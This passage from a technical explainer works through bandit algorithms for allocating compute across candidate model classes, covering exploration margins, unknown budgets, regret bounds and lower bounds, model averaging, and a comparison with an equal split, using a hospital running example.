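The user can multiply the two logarithmic terms by a factor m to get more or less exploration. The formula given earlier for the probability that an inferior class exceeds its permitted share, T^(3 − 4m²) K^(−4m²), comes from adding up the probabilities that individual confidence bounds fail. With margins at their proper width (m = 1), each bound fails with probability of order 1/(TK)⁴. The proof sums these probabilities over every round and every number of quanta that the two classes being compared might have by then. There are at most T³ such combinations, so the total is at most of order T³/(TK)⁴ = 1/(T K⁴). Multiplying the margins by m changes the power 4 to 4m², which gives the general formula.

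For losses of 0 or 1, where κ₂ = √2, copying the algorithm box without κ₂ is the same as setting m = 0.71. The bound on the failure probability is then of order T/K², which is 111 in the example. The run might still go well, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

The other side of the trade is wasted computation. The actual number of quanta for an inferior class can grow much more slowly than the permitted number, as the noise-free calculation shows for both versions of the example:

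| m | Quanta for A, B and C if C is good (R* = 0.15) | Quanta for A, B and C if C is poor (R* = 0.22) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 30, 969 | 1, 851, 148 |
| ½ | 1, 40, 959 | 1, 817, 182 |
| 1 | 1, 50, 949 | 2, 782, 216 |
| 2 | 2, 68, 930 | 4, 713, 283 |

Even with no allowance for chance, a poor C takes 148 quanta. Most of its margin is the complexity penalty, which does not depend on m. Halving m saves only 34 quanta out of 1,000, and correcting κ₂ to √2 adds 28. Reducing m therefore saves little for complex classes, and a tighter penalty, if one can be found, would save far more.

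Work on ordinary bandits, which have no complexity penalty, often favours narrower margins. UCB1's margin is wide enough for the noisiest possible rewards between 0 and 1. *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization* (2019) points out that if the variance were a quarter of that maximum, half the margin would be enough. In *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), raising the constant in a UCB rule from 2 to 3 increased regret by 20–31% in three simulated settings with four arms and 200 rounds.

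Less exploration is not always better, though. In simulations for *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies* (2011), it was better on easy problems, such as those where the best arm's lowest reward is higher than any reward from the other arms. On hard problems, where the best arm sometimes yields less than the second-best arm's average, regret first fell and then rose as exploration increased. *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (2025) likewise finds that the best setting depends on the distribution of rewards, and proposes learning it from earlier tasks. That could suit a company that selects models every week, but the hospital group in the running example has no earlier tasks to learn from.

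An algorithm with low average regret can still, on rare occasions, have very large regret. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that when an algorithm is tuned for the lowest possible expected regret, the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x. Large regret most often arises because the best arm does badly in its first few pulls and the algorithm rarely tries it again. Exploring 1 + b times as much makes the probability fall like 1/x^(1 + b) instead. Exploration grows with the square of the margin, so a margin 41% wider doubles the exploration and makes the probability fall like 1/x².

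Fan and Glynn show that expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds if the best arm's rewards are noisier than the algorithm assumes. The group will select a model once and use it for years, so it can't count on good runs to make up for a bad one. It should therefore keep m at 1 or slightly above, with κ₂ included.

### When the budget is unknown

The index contains T, so the user has to know the budget in advance, and the budget can change which class is better. With C's R* at 0.15, the penalised risks are 0.18 + 0.2/√T for B and 0.15 + 0.8/√T for C. B is the better choice for budgets below 400 quanta, and C is better above 400.

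When the stopping time is unknown, the usual approach is the doubling method from the previous section, which restarts the procedure with twice the budget whenever time remains. Agarwal and colleagues work out the details only for their search over nested classes, and restarting harms the bandit algorithm more than it harms that search.

Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, examine how restarting a bandit algorithm in rounds of doubling length affects its regret. If the regret grows like √T, doubling keeps that rate and multiplies the bound by about 3.4. If it grows like log T, doubling makes it grow at least like (log T)², because the algorithm explores from scratch in every round. For example, ten rounds of 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 quanta total 2,046 quanta. The natural logarithms of the ten lengths add up to 38, while the natural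 logarithm of 2,046 is 7.6.

For logarithmic regret, squaring the guess each time works better. It keeps the rate and multiplies the bound by 4. In model selection, however, squaring can overshoot badly. The guess after 10 and 100 is 10,000, and if computation stops at 200 quanta, the index will have used a final penalty of 0.8 points for C when the correct penalty was 5.7.

Restarts also waste training, a loss that doesn't arise with slot machines. Suppose the first guess is 4 quanta and the real budget is 1,000. The rounds from 4 to 256 use 508 quanta, and the remaining 492 go to a round planned for 512. If every round trains its models from scratch, the final model from class C has trained for about 454 quanta on 113,500 records. A single run with the right T would have given it 949 quanta and 237,250 records.

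Algorithm 3 uses T only as a number in the index, so the user can keep all the models and their counts and replace T with the doubled guess. In the example, C then ends up with about 949 quanta again. Besson and Kaufmann tried this variant on two other index rules and found that it did better than full restarts, though they call it a heuristic because they could not analyse it. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) reports experiments on a different kind of problem in which a method that adapts as it goes also beat one that restarts. Even without a proof, keeping the models seems the better choice here, since restarting would discard the training that the budget was for.

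The first guess should be several times K, because a very short run gives each class hardly more than one quantum. Besson and Kaufmann started at 200 rounds for nine arms. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025), which covers arms that improve as they are pulled, starts at four pulls per arm. For the hospital group's three candidates, that would be 12 quanta.

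## What the allocation rule guarantees

In the worked example, C received 949 of the 1,000 quanta, but that calculation left out noise. With noise, an unlucky start could send much of the budget to the wrong class. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much an inferior class can receive. The best class here is the one with the lowest penalised risk, P_i = R*_i + γ_i(T n_i). The limit for class i depends on its gap Δ_i, the amount by which P_i exceeds the best class's penalised risk.

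### The limit on wasted quanta

Let T_i be the number of quanta that class i has received by the end of the run. Theorem 3 requires Assumption F and a budget of at least K quanta. For every class with a gap above zero, it gives

E[T_i] ≤ (C/n_i) × ((c_i + κ₂√(log T))/Δ_i)^β_i, where β_i = max(1/α_i, 2)

The constants c_i and α_i come from the penalty, which is at most c_i n^(−α_i), and C depends only on β_i. The limit also applies to T_i itself, except with probability at most κ₁/(TK⁴). For three classes, 1,000 quanta and κ₁ = 2, this probability is at most about 1 in 40,000.

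For the usual penalties, α_i is ½ and β_i is 2, so a class with half the gap may take four times as many quanta to rule out. If the penalty shrinks more slowly, with α_i = ¼, halving the gap allows 16 times as many. A penalty that shrinks faster than 1/√n does not help, because the allowance for chance still shrinks as 1/√n. Speed matters only through the division by n_i, so a slow class takes more quanta to rule out.

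If the gaps settle at fixed values as the budget grows, the limit grows only like a power of log T, so the share of the budget that goes to inferior classes shrinks towards zero.

### How the proof works

Write w_i(s) for the whole margin that the index subtracts after s quanta:

w_i(s) = γ_i(n_i s) + κ₂√(log K/(n_i s)) + κ₂√(log T/(n_i s))

The index is then the recorded loss, plus γ_i(T n_i), minus w_i(s). Class i can win a quantum only if its index is no higher than the best class's index. For that to happen, at least one of these must be true:

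- **Class i has been lucky.** Its recorded loss is at least w_i(s) below R*_i.
- **The best class has been unlucky.** Its recorded loss is above its own R* by at least its own margin.
- **Class i has had too little training.** Its gap Δ_i is no more than 2w_i(s).

To see why, suppose that none of them is true. Then the recorded loss of class i is above R*_i − w_i(s), so its index is above P_i − 2w_i(s). Because its gap is more than 2w_i(s), its index is also above the penalised risk of the best class. The best class's recorded loss is less than one margin above its R*, so subtracting the margin puts its index below its penalised risk. The best class therefore has the lower index, and the rule does not give the quantum to class i.

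A deviation this large is very unlikely. Under Assumption F, the probability that a recorded loss exceeds R*_i by more than γ_i(n) + κ₂ε is at most κ₁exp(−4nε²), and the same bound holds for a loss that falls below R*_i by that much. Since ε = √(log K/n) + √(log T/n), ε² is at least (log K + log T)/n, and the probability is at most κ₁/(TK)⁴. This bound also applies to the probability that the best class records a loss that is too high by the same margin.

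Too little training is not a matter of chance, and enough quanta always cure it. The penalty is at most c_i n^(−α_i) and the other two terms shrink like 1/√n, so the whole margin is at most

(c_i + κ₂√(log K) + κ₂√(log T)) / (n_i s)^(1/β_i)

Twice this amount is below the gap as soon as s is greater than

τ_i = (1/n_i) × (2(c_i + κ₂√(log K) + κ₂√(log T))/Δ_i)^β_i

Beyond this threshold, class i can win another quantum only through luck. (The printed lemma attaches the threshold to the best class's count, but the proof applies it to the count of class i.)

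We now add up the probabilities of a lucky result over every round and every number of quanta the two classes might have, as in the earlier discussion of narrower margins. There are fewer than T³/3 combinations, and each contributes at most 2κ₁/(TK)⁴, so the expected number of quanta that class i wins beyond τ_i is below κ₁/(TK⁴). By Markov's inequality, the probability that it wins even one such quantum is also below κ₁/(TK⁴). Since K is at most T, we can replace √(log K) with √(log T) to get the form in the theorem, with C at most 2 × 4^β_i, which is 32 when β_i = 2.

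This sum counts the same events many times. Whether class i looks too good after 20 quanta doesn't depend on the round in which it reaches 20, so it is enough to count each class's possible totals once. That leaves 2T events instead of T³/3 combinations, and the failure probability falls to 2κ₁/(T³K⁴). The tighter count also shows that narrower margins are less risky than the theorem implies. Multiplying the two logarithmic terms by m = 0.71, which is equivalent to omitting κ₂ for losses of 0 or 1, still gives a failure probability of only about 2κ₁/(TK²), or 1 in 2,250 for the example. This holds if the index uses log T, as in the proof, rather than log t, as in the printed algorithm.

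### Classes with finite VC dimension

If class i has VC dimension d_i, we can take α_i = ½ and c_i = √d_i. Theorem 3 then becomes Corollary 3:

E[T_i] ≤ C × max(d_i, κ₂² log T) / (n_i Δ_i²)

The larger of the two quantities in the numerator determines the limit, and it is nearly always d_i. With κ₂ = 1 and d_i = 40, log T exceeds d_i only after e⁴⁰ quanta, which is more than 10¹⁷. The compute needed to rule out any class of moderate complexity is therefore essentially d_i/(n_i Δ_i²), whatever the budget. This agrees with the noise-free calculation, where removing the allowance for chance altogether saved little.

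### Could another rule do better?

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower bound for ordinary bandits, where pulling an arm does not change it. They consider rules that perform well on every problem, in the sense that regret always grows more slowly than any power of T. Any such rule must pull each inferior arm at least about log T/KL times in a long run. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pull provides, on average, that the arm is not as good as the best one. For two arms with error rates p and q, where q is the lower,

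KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between arms with error rates of 25% and 15% is 0.034, so a rule that plays 100,000 rounds must pull the worse arm about 340 times.

The proof compares two worlds. In the real one, the arm has an error rate of 25%. In the other, its error rate is slightly below 15%, which makes it the best arm. Suppose that a rule typically stops pulling this arm after 100 pulls. The results that lead it to stop also occur in the other world, but less often by a factor of about e^(100 × 0.034), or 30. When they occur there, the rule stops pulling the best arm and loses a little in nearly every later round, so its regret in that world grows in proportion to T. To prevent this, the rule must pull the arm until the factor is close to T, which takes about (log T)/KL pulls, where KL is the 0.034 in the exponent.

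Agarwal and colleagues use this result to argue that Corollary 3 is nearly optimal. An ordinary arm is a model class with no complexity penalty. When two error rates are close, KL is roughly Δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so both bounds grow like log T/Δ², but their constants differ greatly. For the two arms above, with 100,000 rounds and κ₂ = √2, the threshold τ_i is about 14,300 pulls and the lower bound is 340.

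The comparison also leaves out the larger part of the limit. Setting the penalty to zero removes d_i, which determines the number of quanta for most model classes. The Lai–Robbins bound shows that no good rule can avoid the log T/Δ² part, but it leaves open whether a better rule could rule out a poor complex class with far fewer than d_i/(n_i Δ_i²) quanta.

### The thresholds in the worked example

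The example had a simple, fast class A, an intermediate class B, and a complex, slow class C, which was the best. With κ₂ = 1, these are the thresholds:

| Class | Gap Δ_i | Margin after one quantum, w_i | Threshold τ_i | Noise-free quanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.076 | 0.108 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.316 | 3,300 | 50 |

Since β_i is 2, the threshold is simply (2w_i/Δ_i)². After about 8 quanta, only luck can give A another one. B's threshold is more than three times the whole budget, so the theorem does not prevent B from taking every quantum after the opening round. (The rounded constant C = 32 makes both limits looser still, at 46 and about 21,000.)

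The threshold for B is far above the noise-free figure because the theorem has to allow for the worst luck that the bounds permit. At the end of the noise-free run, C's margin is still 3.4 percentage points, which lowers C's index. B therefore stops being chosen once its margin falls to its gap plus C's margin, which is 1.1 + 3.4 = 4.5 points. In the worst case, C's losses are too high by its whole margin, which cancels the 3.4 points, and B's losses are too low by B's whole margin. B's margin then has to fall to half its gap, or 0.55 points, which is about an eighth of 4.5 points and takes about 65 times as many samples.

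The weak limit for B matters less than it seems, because B is nearly as good as C. Each quantum that goes to B instead of C adds 0.011 to the cumulative regret, so even 1,000 of them add only 11. If the group ended up with class B, its penalised risk would be 1.1 points higher than necessary. For classes with B's speed and complexity but other gaps, the most regret that the limits allow is as follows:

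| Gap | Threshold | Quanta possible out of 1,000 | Most regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.011 | 3,300 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.020 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 0.050 | 160 | 160 | 8 |
| 0.100 | 40 | 40 | 4 |

Regret is highest for a gap of 2 points, where the threshold equals the budget. It is lower for smaller gaps because each mistake adds less regret, and for larger gaps because the class is easier to rule out. Jamieson and Jain find the same pattern for two ordinary arms, where regret is highest for a gap of about 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor.

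The gap also depends on the budget. B's gap rises from zero at 400 quanta, where C overtakes B, to 0.011 at 1,000 and 0.024 at 10,000, so a larger budget makes the two classes easier to tell apart.

### Regret without assumptions about the gaps

Theorem 3 gives no limit when a gap is zero, and the user doesn't know the gaps. Proposition 2 avoids the problem by bounding the cumulative regret, ΣΔ_i T_i, instead of each count. It assumes α_i is the same for every class, so there is a single β.

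The proof picks a cut-off g and divides the classes into those with gaps up to g and those with larger gaps. Classes with small gaps add at most gT to the regret, even if they take the whole budget. For a class with a larger gap, Theorem 3 limits the regret to

Δ_i T_i ≤ C b_i^β / (n_i Δ_i^(β − 1)) ≤ C b_i^β / (n_i g^(β − 1)), with b_i = c_i + κ₂√(log T)

Writing S for the sum of C b_i^β/n_i over all classes, we get

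ΣΔ_i T_i ≤ gT + S/g^(β − 1)

The algorithm never uses g, so the proof is free to choose the value that makes the right side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = ((β − 1)S/T)^(1/β). For β = 2 this is g = √(S/T), the two terms are equal, and the total is 2√(ST). For general β, Agarwal and colleagues state the result as

ΣΔ_i T_i ≤ 2e T^(1 − 1/β) S^(1/β)

with probability at least 1 − κ₁/(TK³). If α = ½, regret therefore grows like √T, apart from the logarithm inside S, and the average regret per quantum falls like 1/√T. If α = ¼, regret grows like T^(3/4).

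The bound is too loose to be useful for the example at 1,000 quanta. Even with the sharper constants from the thresholds, 2√(ST) is about 137, whereas giving every quantum to A, the worst class, would give a regret of only 76. Most of S comes from C because the formula must cover the possibility that a complex class is inferior. Someone who knew the gaps could instead add the limits for each class, which are 0.6 for A and 11 for B. Proposition 2 is still useful because it holds without knowledge of the gaps and shows how regret grows.

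No method can improve on this growth by much. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that for any number of arms K ≥ 2 and any number of rounds T, some distribution of rewards makes the expected regret of every algorithm at least

(1/20) × min(√(KT), T)

Jamieson and Jain give a short proof of nearly the same bound for normally distributed rewards with variance 1. In the first of two problems, arm 1 has a mean reward of Δ and the others have a mean reward of 0. At least one of the other K − 1 arms gets no more than T/(K − 1) pulls on average. The second problem is identical except that this arm has a mean reward of 2Δ. An algorithm loses at least ΔT/2 in the second problem if it gives arm 1 at least half the pulls, and at least ΔT/2 in the first if it gives arm 1 fewer than half. If Δ = √((K − 1)/(4T)), the algorithm pulls the changed arm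 too rarely to tell the two problems apart reliably, so its expected regret is at least √((K − 1)T)/16 in at least one of them. For K = 3 and T = 1,000, Δ is 0.022 and the lower bound on regret is 2.8.

UCB1's regret grows like log T when the arms are fixed and T then increases. This is consistent with the √T lower bound of Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, which applies to rewards chosen after T is known, with a gap between arms just too small to detect in T rounds. Which bound is more relevant depends on whether the budget is large enough to detect the actual gaps.

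As with the Lai–Robbins bound, the argument carries over to model selection because an ordinary arm can be treated as a model class without a penalty. Proposition 2 matches the resulting bound in its dependence on K and T, up to logarithmic factors, when the sampling rates and complexities are of similar size.

### Returning the most-queried class

Low cumulative regret means that most of the computation went to good classes. However, the hospital group needs one model at the end, and Algorithm 3 returns the class that received the most quanta.

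Theorem 3 guarantees that the class with the most quanta is the best class if the thresholds of the other classes are small enough compared with the budget. For example, if those thresholds add up to less than T/2, the best class must have more than half of all the quanta. A weaker condition is also enough: T minus the sum of those thresholds must exceed the largest of them. The total probability of failure across all classes is at most κ₁/(TK³).

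The example does not meet this condition at 1,000 quanta, because of B. At 2,600 quanta, B's gap has grown to 0.018 and its threshold has fallen to about 1,250. A's threshold is 7, which leaves at least 1,340 quanta for C, so the algorithm returns C with high probability. C is also the likely winner at 1,000 quanta, where it leads 949 to 50 in the noise-free calculation, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

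If the condition fails, the thresholds still limit the damage. The most-queried class must have at least T/K quanta, since the K totals add up to T. A class can have that many only if its threshold is at least T/K or it was very lucky. Solving for the gap with β = 2 gives, with high probability,

Δ_i ≤ 2w_i √(K/T)

for whichever class the algorithm returns. In the example, the right side is 0.012 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.113 for C. The algorithm will therefore almost certainly not return A, whose gap is 0.076, but it could return B. The large value for C shows where the guarantee is weak. If C's R* were 0.22, as in the second version of the example, its gap would be 0.059, and nothing in the theorem would rule out returning it at this budget. The noise-free calculation gives it only 216 quanta in that case, so the danger is much smaller than the bound suggests.

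### Drawing the answer at random

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, mention another way to choose the final arm, which is to recommend arm i with probability T_i/n after n rounds, where T_i is the number of rounds spent on arm i. The expected gap of the recommended arm is then exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by n, so dividing any bound on expected cumulative regret by n gives a bound on the expected gap.

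In the noise-free example, the random draw would return C with probability 95%, B with probability 5% and A with probability 0.1%. The expected gap of 0.0006 is excellent, but one run in 20 would return B purely by chance, even though the counts clearly favour C. The random draw is more useful as a proof technique, because it needs no conditions on the gaps or the loss.

The guarantee also bounds the gap of a class, not the risk of a trained model. The penalised risk is defined as if the class had received the whole budget, but a class drawn after one quantum has a model trained on only that quantum.

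### Averaging the models

Theorem 4 bounds the risk of an actual model. Let f_t be the model that the algorithm trains in round t. The theorem returns their average,

f̄ = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_T)/T

which mixes models from different classes and from different stages of training. A class that received many quanta has a large weight in the average.

The proof starts from Proposition 2, which shows that the classes chosen over the run have, on average, a penalised risk close to the best. The risk of each f_t is at most R* for its class plus twice its margin at that point. Early models have large margins, but including them in the average increases the bound by only a constant factor. For β = 2, the margins shrink like 1/√s, and the sum of 1/√s over T_i quanta is at most 2√T_i, twice what it would be if every model were as well trained as the last one. The total over all classes is largest when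 the classes with large margins get the most quanta, but it is still of order T^(1 − 1/β).

Everything so far concerns the average of the risks, and the returned model is an average of functions. To connect the two, the proof needs

R(f̄) ≤ (R(f_1) + … + R(f_T))/T

This is Jensen's inequality. It requires the risk to be convex, meaning that the average of two functions never has a higher risk than the average of their risks. Suppose a patient did return, and two models had given this a probability of 0.9 and 0.5. Their logarithmic losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged prediction is 0.7, which has a lower loss of 0.357.

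With classification error, this can fail. Three classifiers might all be right on 40% of patients, while only one is right on each of the other 60%. If each classifier is the right one for a third of those remaining patients, each has an error rate of 40%, but a majority vote is wrong on 60%. The majority vote's error rate can't exceed twice the average error rate, because at least half of the votes must be wrong whenever the majority is.

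The loss has to be convex in the predictions, but not in the parameters. Averaging the predicted probabilities of any set of models is therefore fine under squared or logarithmic loss, even if training them was not a convex problem. Averaging the weights of neural networks may not work, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and the average of their weights may compute a different function. Decision trees with different splits have no shared parameters to average. The user therefore has to keep the separate networks or trees and average their outputs for every patient. For linear models, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the weights, so the result is a single linear model.

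It is enough to keep the final model of each class, weighted by T_i/T, rather than all 1,000 models, which would be impractical. The same proof applies, and the bound improves because each final model has the smallest margin in its class. In the example, the margins' contribution to the bound falls from 13.7 points to 6.9, and the group stores only three models.

When the loss isn't convex, the algorithm can pick a round uniformly at random and return the model trained in that round instead of the average. Its expected risk equals the average of the risks across rounds, which the proof bounds before it uses Jensen's inequality.

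### A misprint in Theorem 4

As printed, Theorem 4 states that with high probability R(f̄) is at most the penalised risk of the best class plus two terms. One of them comes from the regret and reads

2eκ₂ T^(−β) √(log T) (ΣC/n_i)^(1/β)

The exponent of T appears to be a misprint. Proposition 2 bounds the total regret by a multiple of T^(1 − 1/β), and dividing by the T rounds gives

T^(1 − 1/β)/T = T^(−1/β)

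The proof in the appendix of Agarwal and colleagues' paper has T^(−1/β) in the same place. For β = 2 and 1,000 quanta, the printed factor is one millionth and the correct factor is 0.032. Anyone who used the printed formula to choose a budget would conclude that the loss from exploration is negligible.

The misprint does not affect the overall rate, because the other term, from the margins, correctly contains T^(−1/β). For β = 2, both terms shrink like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret term also omits c_i, which appears in Proposition 2. This omission is harmless only if c_i is no larger than a modest multiple of κ₂√(log T). In the example, c_i is 12.6 for class C and √(log T) is 2.6, so it is safer to use the bound in Proposition 2 divided by T.

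### What the hospital group should keep

If one class has most of the quanta, the group can keep that class's latest model. If two classes have similar totals, the counts are weak evidence for choosing between them, and a direct comparison is better. The group has ten million records, so it can set aside 100,000 before the run starts and test the final model of each class on them.

Once the budget is spent, only the models' current performance matters, so a held-out test is a good way to choose among them, even though it was a poor guide to allocation. With three models and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts every held-out error rate within 0.5 percentage points of the true one. The model with the lowest held-out error is therefore at most 1 percentage point worse than the best of the three. This bound requires no complexity penalty or convex loss, and testing takes little time compared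 with training.

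## Comparison with exhaustive selection and an equal split

Without a bandit method, the hospital group could train all three candidates on all ten million records, but this would take 200 + 833 + 1,000 = 2,033 minutes, about twice its budget. It could instead split its budget equally, giving each candidate 333 minutes, but the network would then process only 3.3 million records. Whether a bandit method improves on the equal split depends on how fast the candidates process data and how far apart their penalised risks are.

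### What each strategy costs and guarantees

Under an equal split, class i trains on T n_i/K samples. The user then applies the classical rule, after raising each penalty by about √(log K/n) to allow for K comparisons. Let R*, n* and γ* be the lowest risk, sampling rate and penalty of the best class. Agarwal and colleagues give the resulting guarantee, which holds with high probability, as roughly

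R(f) ≤ R* + γ*(T n*/K) + O(√(K log K/(T n*)))

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The last term is the allowance √(log K/n) at the best class's sample size, n = T n*/K.

For penalties that shrink like 1/√n, Theorem 4 gives the bandit's averaged model the bound

R(f̄) ≤ R* + γ*(T n*) + O(√(log T × Σ(1/n_i)/T))

where the sum runs over all K classes.

An equal split gives each of the K classes 1/K of the budget, which multiplies the penalty by √K, or 3.2 for ten classes and 10 for a hundred. The number of classes matters much less when every class can train on all the data, because the allowance for K comparisons grows only as √(log K), which is 1.5 for ten classes and 2.1 for a hundred.

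The table sets the four strategies side by side, leaving out constant factors:

| Strategy | Quanta used | Penalty of the best class | Chance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | T | γ*(T n*) | √(1/(T n*)) |
| Exhaustive selection on N records | N × Σ(1/n_i) | γ*(N) | √(log K/N) |
| Equal split | T | γ*(T n*/K) | √(K log K/(T n*)) |
| Bandit | T | γ*(T n*) | √(log T × Σ(1/n_i)/T) |

The bandit appears to incur no more than the oracle's penalty, partly because the notation hides a term in the full form of Theorem 4 that contains the complexity of every class. For classes with VC dimension d_i, this term is about √(Σ(d_i/n_i)/T), which is at least as large as the oracle's penalty. A fair comparison is therefore between Σ(d_i/n_i) for the bandit and K d*/n* for the equal split, where d* is the best class's dimension. If all classes are about equally complex, the dimensions cancel, which leaves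 Agarwal and colleagues' comparison between Σ(1/n_i) and K/n*.

### Fast and slow candidates

Suppose there are ten equally complex classes, and the best one is slow. It processes 100 samples per quantum, and the other nine process 10,000 each. Then

Σ(1/n_i) = 1/100 + 9/10,000 = 0.0109 and K/n* = 10/100 = 0.1

These numbers appear under a square root, so the bandit's term is about a third of the equal split's, ignoring logarithms. If instead the best class processes 10,000 samples per quantum and the other nine process 100, then

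Σ(1/n_i) = 1/10,000 + 9/100 = 0.0901 and K/n* = 10/10,000 = 0.001

Now the bandit's term is 9.5 times the equal split's.

This is because an optimistic rule has to rule out every inferior class, and slower classes take more quanta to rule out. Nine inferior classes can therefore use up most of the budget if they are slow, but they use hardly any of it if they are fast.

The noise-free calculation from the earlier worked example shows how large the effect can be. Every class has a VC dimension of 10, each rival has a gap of 5 percentage points, T = 1,000 and κ₂ = 1. When the best class is slow, it receives 991 quanta and each rival receives one. When the best class is fast, it receives only about 14 quanta, and each of the nine slow rivals receives about 110. Algorithm 3 returns the class with the most quanta, so in the second case it would return a class 5 points worse than the best, even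 without noise. The equal split gives every class 100 quanta and picks the best class by a margin of nearly 7 points.

A held-out test of the ten final models would probably correct the choice. But the best class would have trained on about 140,000 samples, compared with a million under the equal split. The bandit needs a larger budget to avoid this problem. With 10,000 quanta and the same gaps, it uses about 230 quanta to rule out each rival and gives the remaining 7,900 to the best class.

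Within the budget, exhaustive selection can train every class on N = T/Σ(1/n_i) records, which is another way to see where Σ(1/n_i) comes from. Substituting this N into its chance term gives √(log K × Σ(1/n_i)/T), which is the bandit's term with log K in place of log T. In the worst case, then, the bandit's guarantee is about as good as that of exhaustive selection on a subsample. The equal split gives every class the same amount of time. Exhaustive selection spends most of its time on the slow classes, because they take longer to process the same number of records, and this is a good use of time only if the best class is slow.

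### The three classes again

The earlier example with classes A, B and C had a budget of 1,000 quanta. Class C, which is complex and slow, was the best class when its lowest risk was 0.15, and B was the best when C's lowest risk was 0.22. The table shows how much training the best class receives and the penalty that remains, again without noise:

| Strategy | Quanta for C when C is best | C's penalty | Quanta for B when B is best | B's penalty |
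|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1,000 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 0.0063 |
| Bandit | 949 | 0.026 | 782 | 0.0072 |
| Equal split | 333 | 0.044 | 333 | 0.011 |
| Exhaustive selection on 190,000 records | 762 | 0.029 | 190 | 0.014 |

The bandit is close to the oracle in both versions. Exhaustive selection, which gives every class 1,000 quanta, would match the oracle's penalties but use 3,000 quanta.

The equal split would also fail to choose C when C is best. B is the better class for budgets below 400 quanta, and an equal split gives each class only 333. At that budget, the sum of risk and penalty is 0.191 for B and 0.194 for C, so the classical rule chooses B. Under the bandit's allocation, the sum for C falls to 0.176.

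When B is best, the theoretical bounds favour the equal split (Σ(d_i/n_i) is 0.68 and K d*/n* is 0.12), but the bandit gives B more than twice as much training as the equal split does. This is because the bounds have to hold for any gaps, including ones that are hard to detect, while A and C are both worse than B by about 6 points or more.

### How the bandit's advantage can be large or absent

Agarwal and colleagues state that, when every gap is above zero, almost all of a large enough budget goes to the best class. This seems to conflict with their statement that no strategy can outperform the equal split if all classes have similar costs. With equal costs, Σ(1/n_i) and K/n* are equal, and the √(KT) lower bound on regret shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

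The difference is the same as between the log T and √T bounds on regret: the first statement holds the gaps fixed while the budget grows, and the second concerns gaps just too small to detect. To see what happens in between, take ten classes that each process 1,000 samples per quantum and have a VC dimension of 10, again with 1,000 quanta:

| Gap of each rival | Quanta for the best class | Its penalty |
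|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 958 | 0.3 points |
| 1 point | 235 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 points | 108 | 1.0 points |

The oracle's penalty is 0.3 points and the equal split's is 1.0 points. When the gaps between classes are large, the bandit trains the best class almost as much as the oracle would. When the gaps are tiny, the indices stay close together and the bandit divides the budget almost equally. The bandit can therefore outperform the equal split on some datasets, although no strategy has a better guarantee across all gaps, up to constants and logarithms. A user who expects large differences between candidates that need similar amounts of computation has good reason to use the bandit.

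### Can an adaptive rule always match or beat equal sampling?

A worst-case bound does not settle whether an adaptive rule could do at least as well as an equal split on every problem and better on some. *Open Problem* (Qin, 2022) lists this as an unsolved question for ordinary bandits. The comparison uses the probability of returning the wrong arm after T pulls, which falls roughly like e^(−rT) for a sensible rule. A better rule has a higher rate r.

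For two arms whose outcomes are 0 or 1, the answer is no. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, proved that any rule at least as good as equal sampling on every problem has exactly the same rate as equal sampling on every problem. A rule that does better on some pair of arms must therefore do worse on another pair. For arms with error rates p and q, the rate of equal sampling is

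r = −log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

With error rates of 25% and 15%, r is 0.0079. After 1,000 pulls, the probability of choosing the wrong arm is of the order of e^(−7.9), or 1 in 2,800.

The proof depends on what a rule does when two arms are nearly equal. With true error rates of 25% and 15%, the most likely way to choose the wrong arm is for both to record about 20% by chance, with the worse arm slightly ahead. The probability of this depends on how the rule divides its pulls while the two records look alike. If the rule favoured one arm then, it would do worse than an even division on some other pair of error rates. A rule that never does worse than equal sampling must therefore divide its pulls evenly between nearly equal arms, which limits its rate on all other pairs.

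Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) observed in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* that sampling two such arms equally comes very close to the best achievable rate. For error rates of 25% and 15%, the best fixed split gives the better arm 48.4% of the pulls and raises the rate by only 0.1%. Even for error rates of 10% and 1%, the improvement is about 3%. The best split depends on the unknown error rates, and Degenne (2023) proved in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that no single rule can match its performance on every problem.

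For two arms with normally distributed outcomes and known standard deviations, Wang and colleagues note that the best fixed split divides the pulls in proportion to those standard deviations, so equal sampling is not always best. We can apply this rule to candidates with different speeds if we ignore the effect of training. Assuming that single losses are equally noisy, the average loss over one quantum has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n_i. The group should then give 31% of the time to the linear model (50,000 records per minute) and 69% to the network (10,000). An equal split would give the network 50%, and exhaustive selection would give it 83%.

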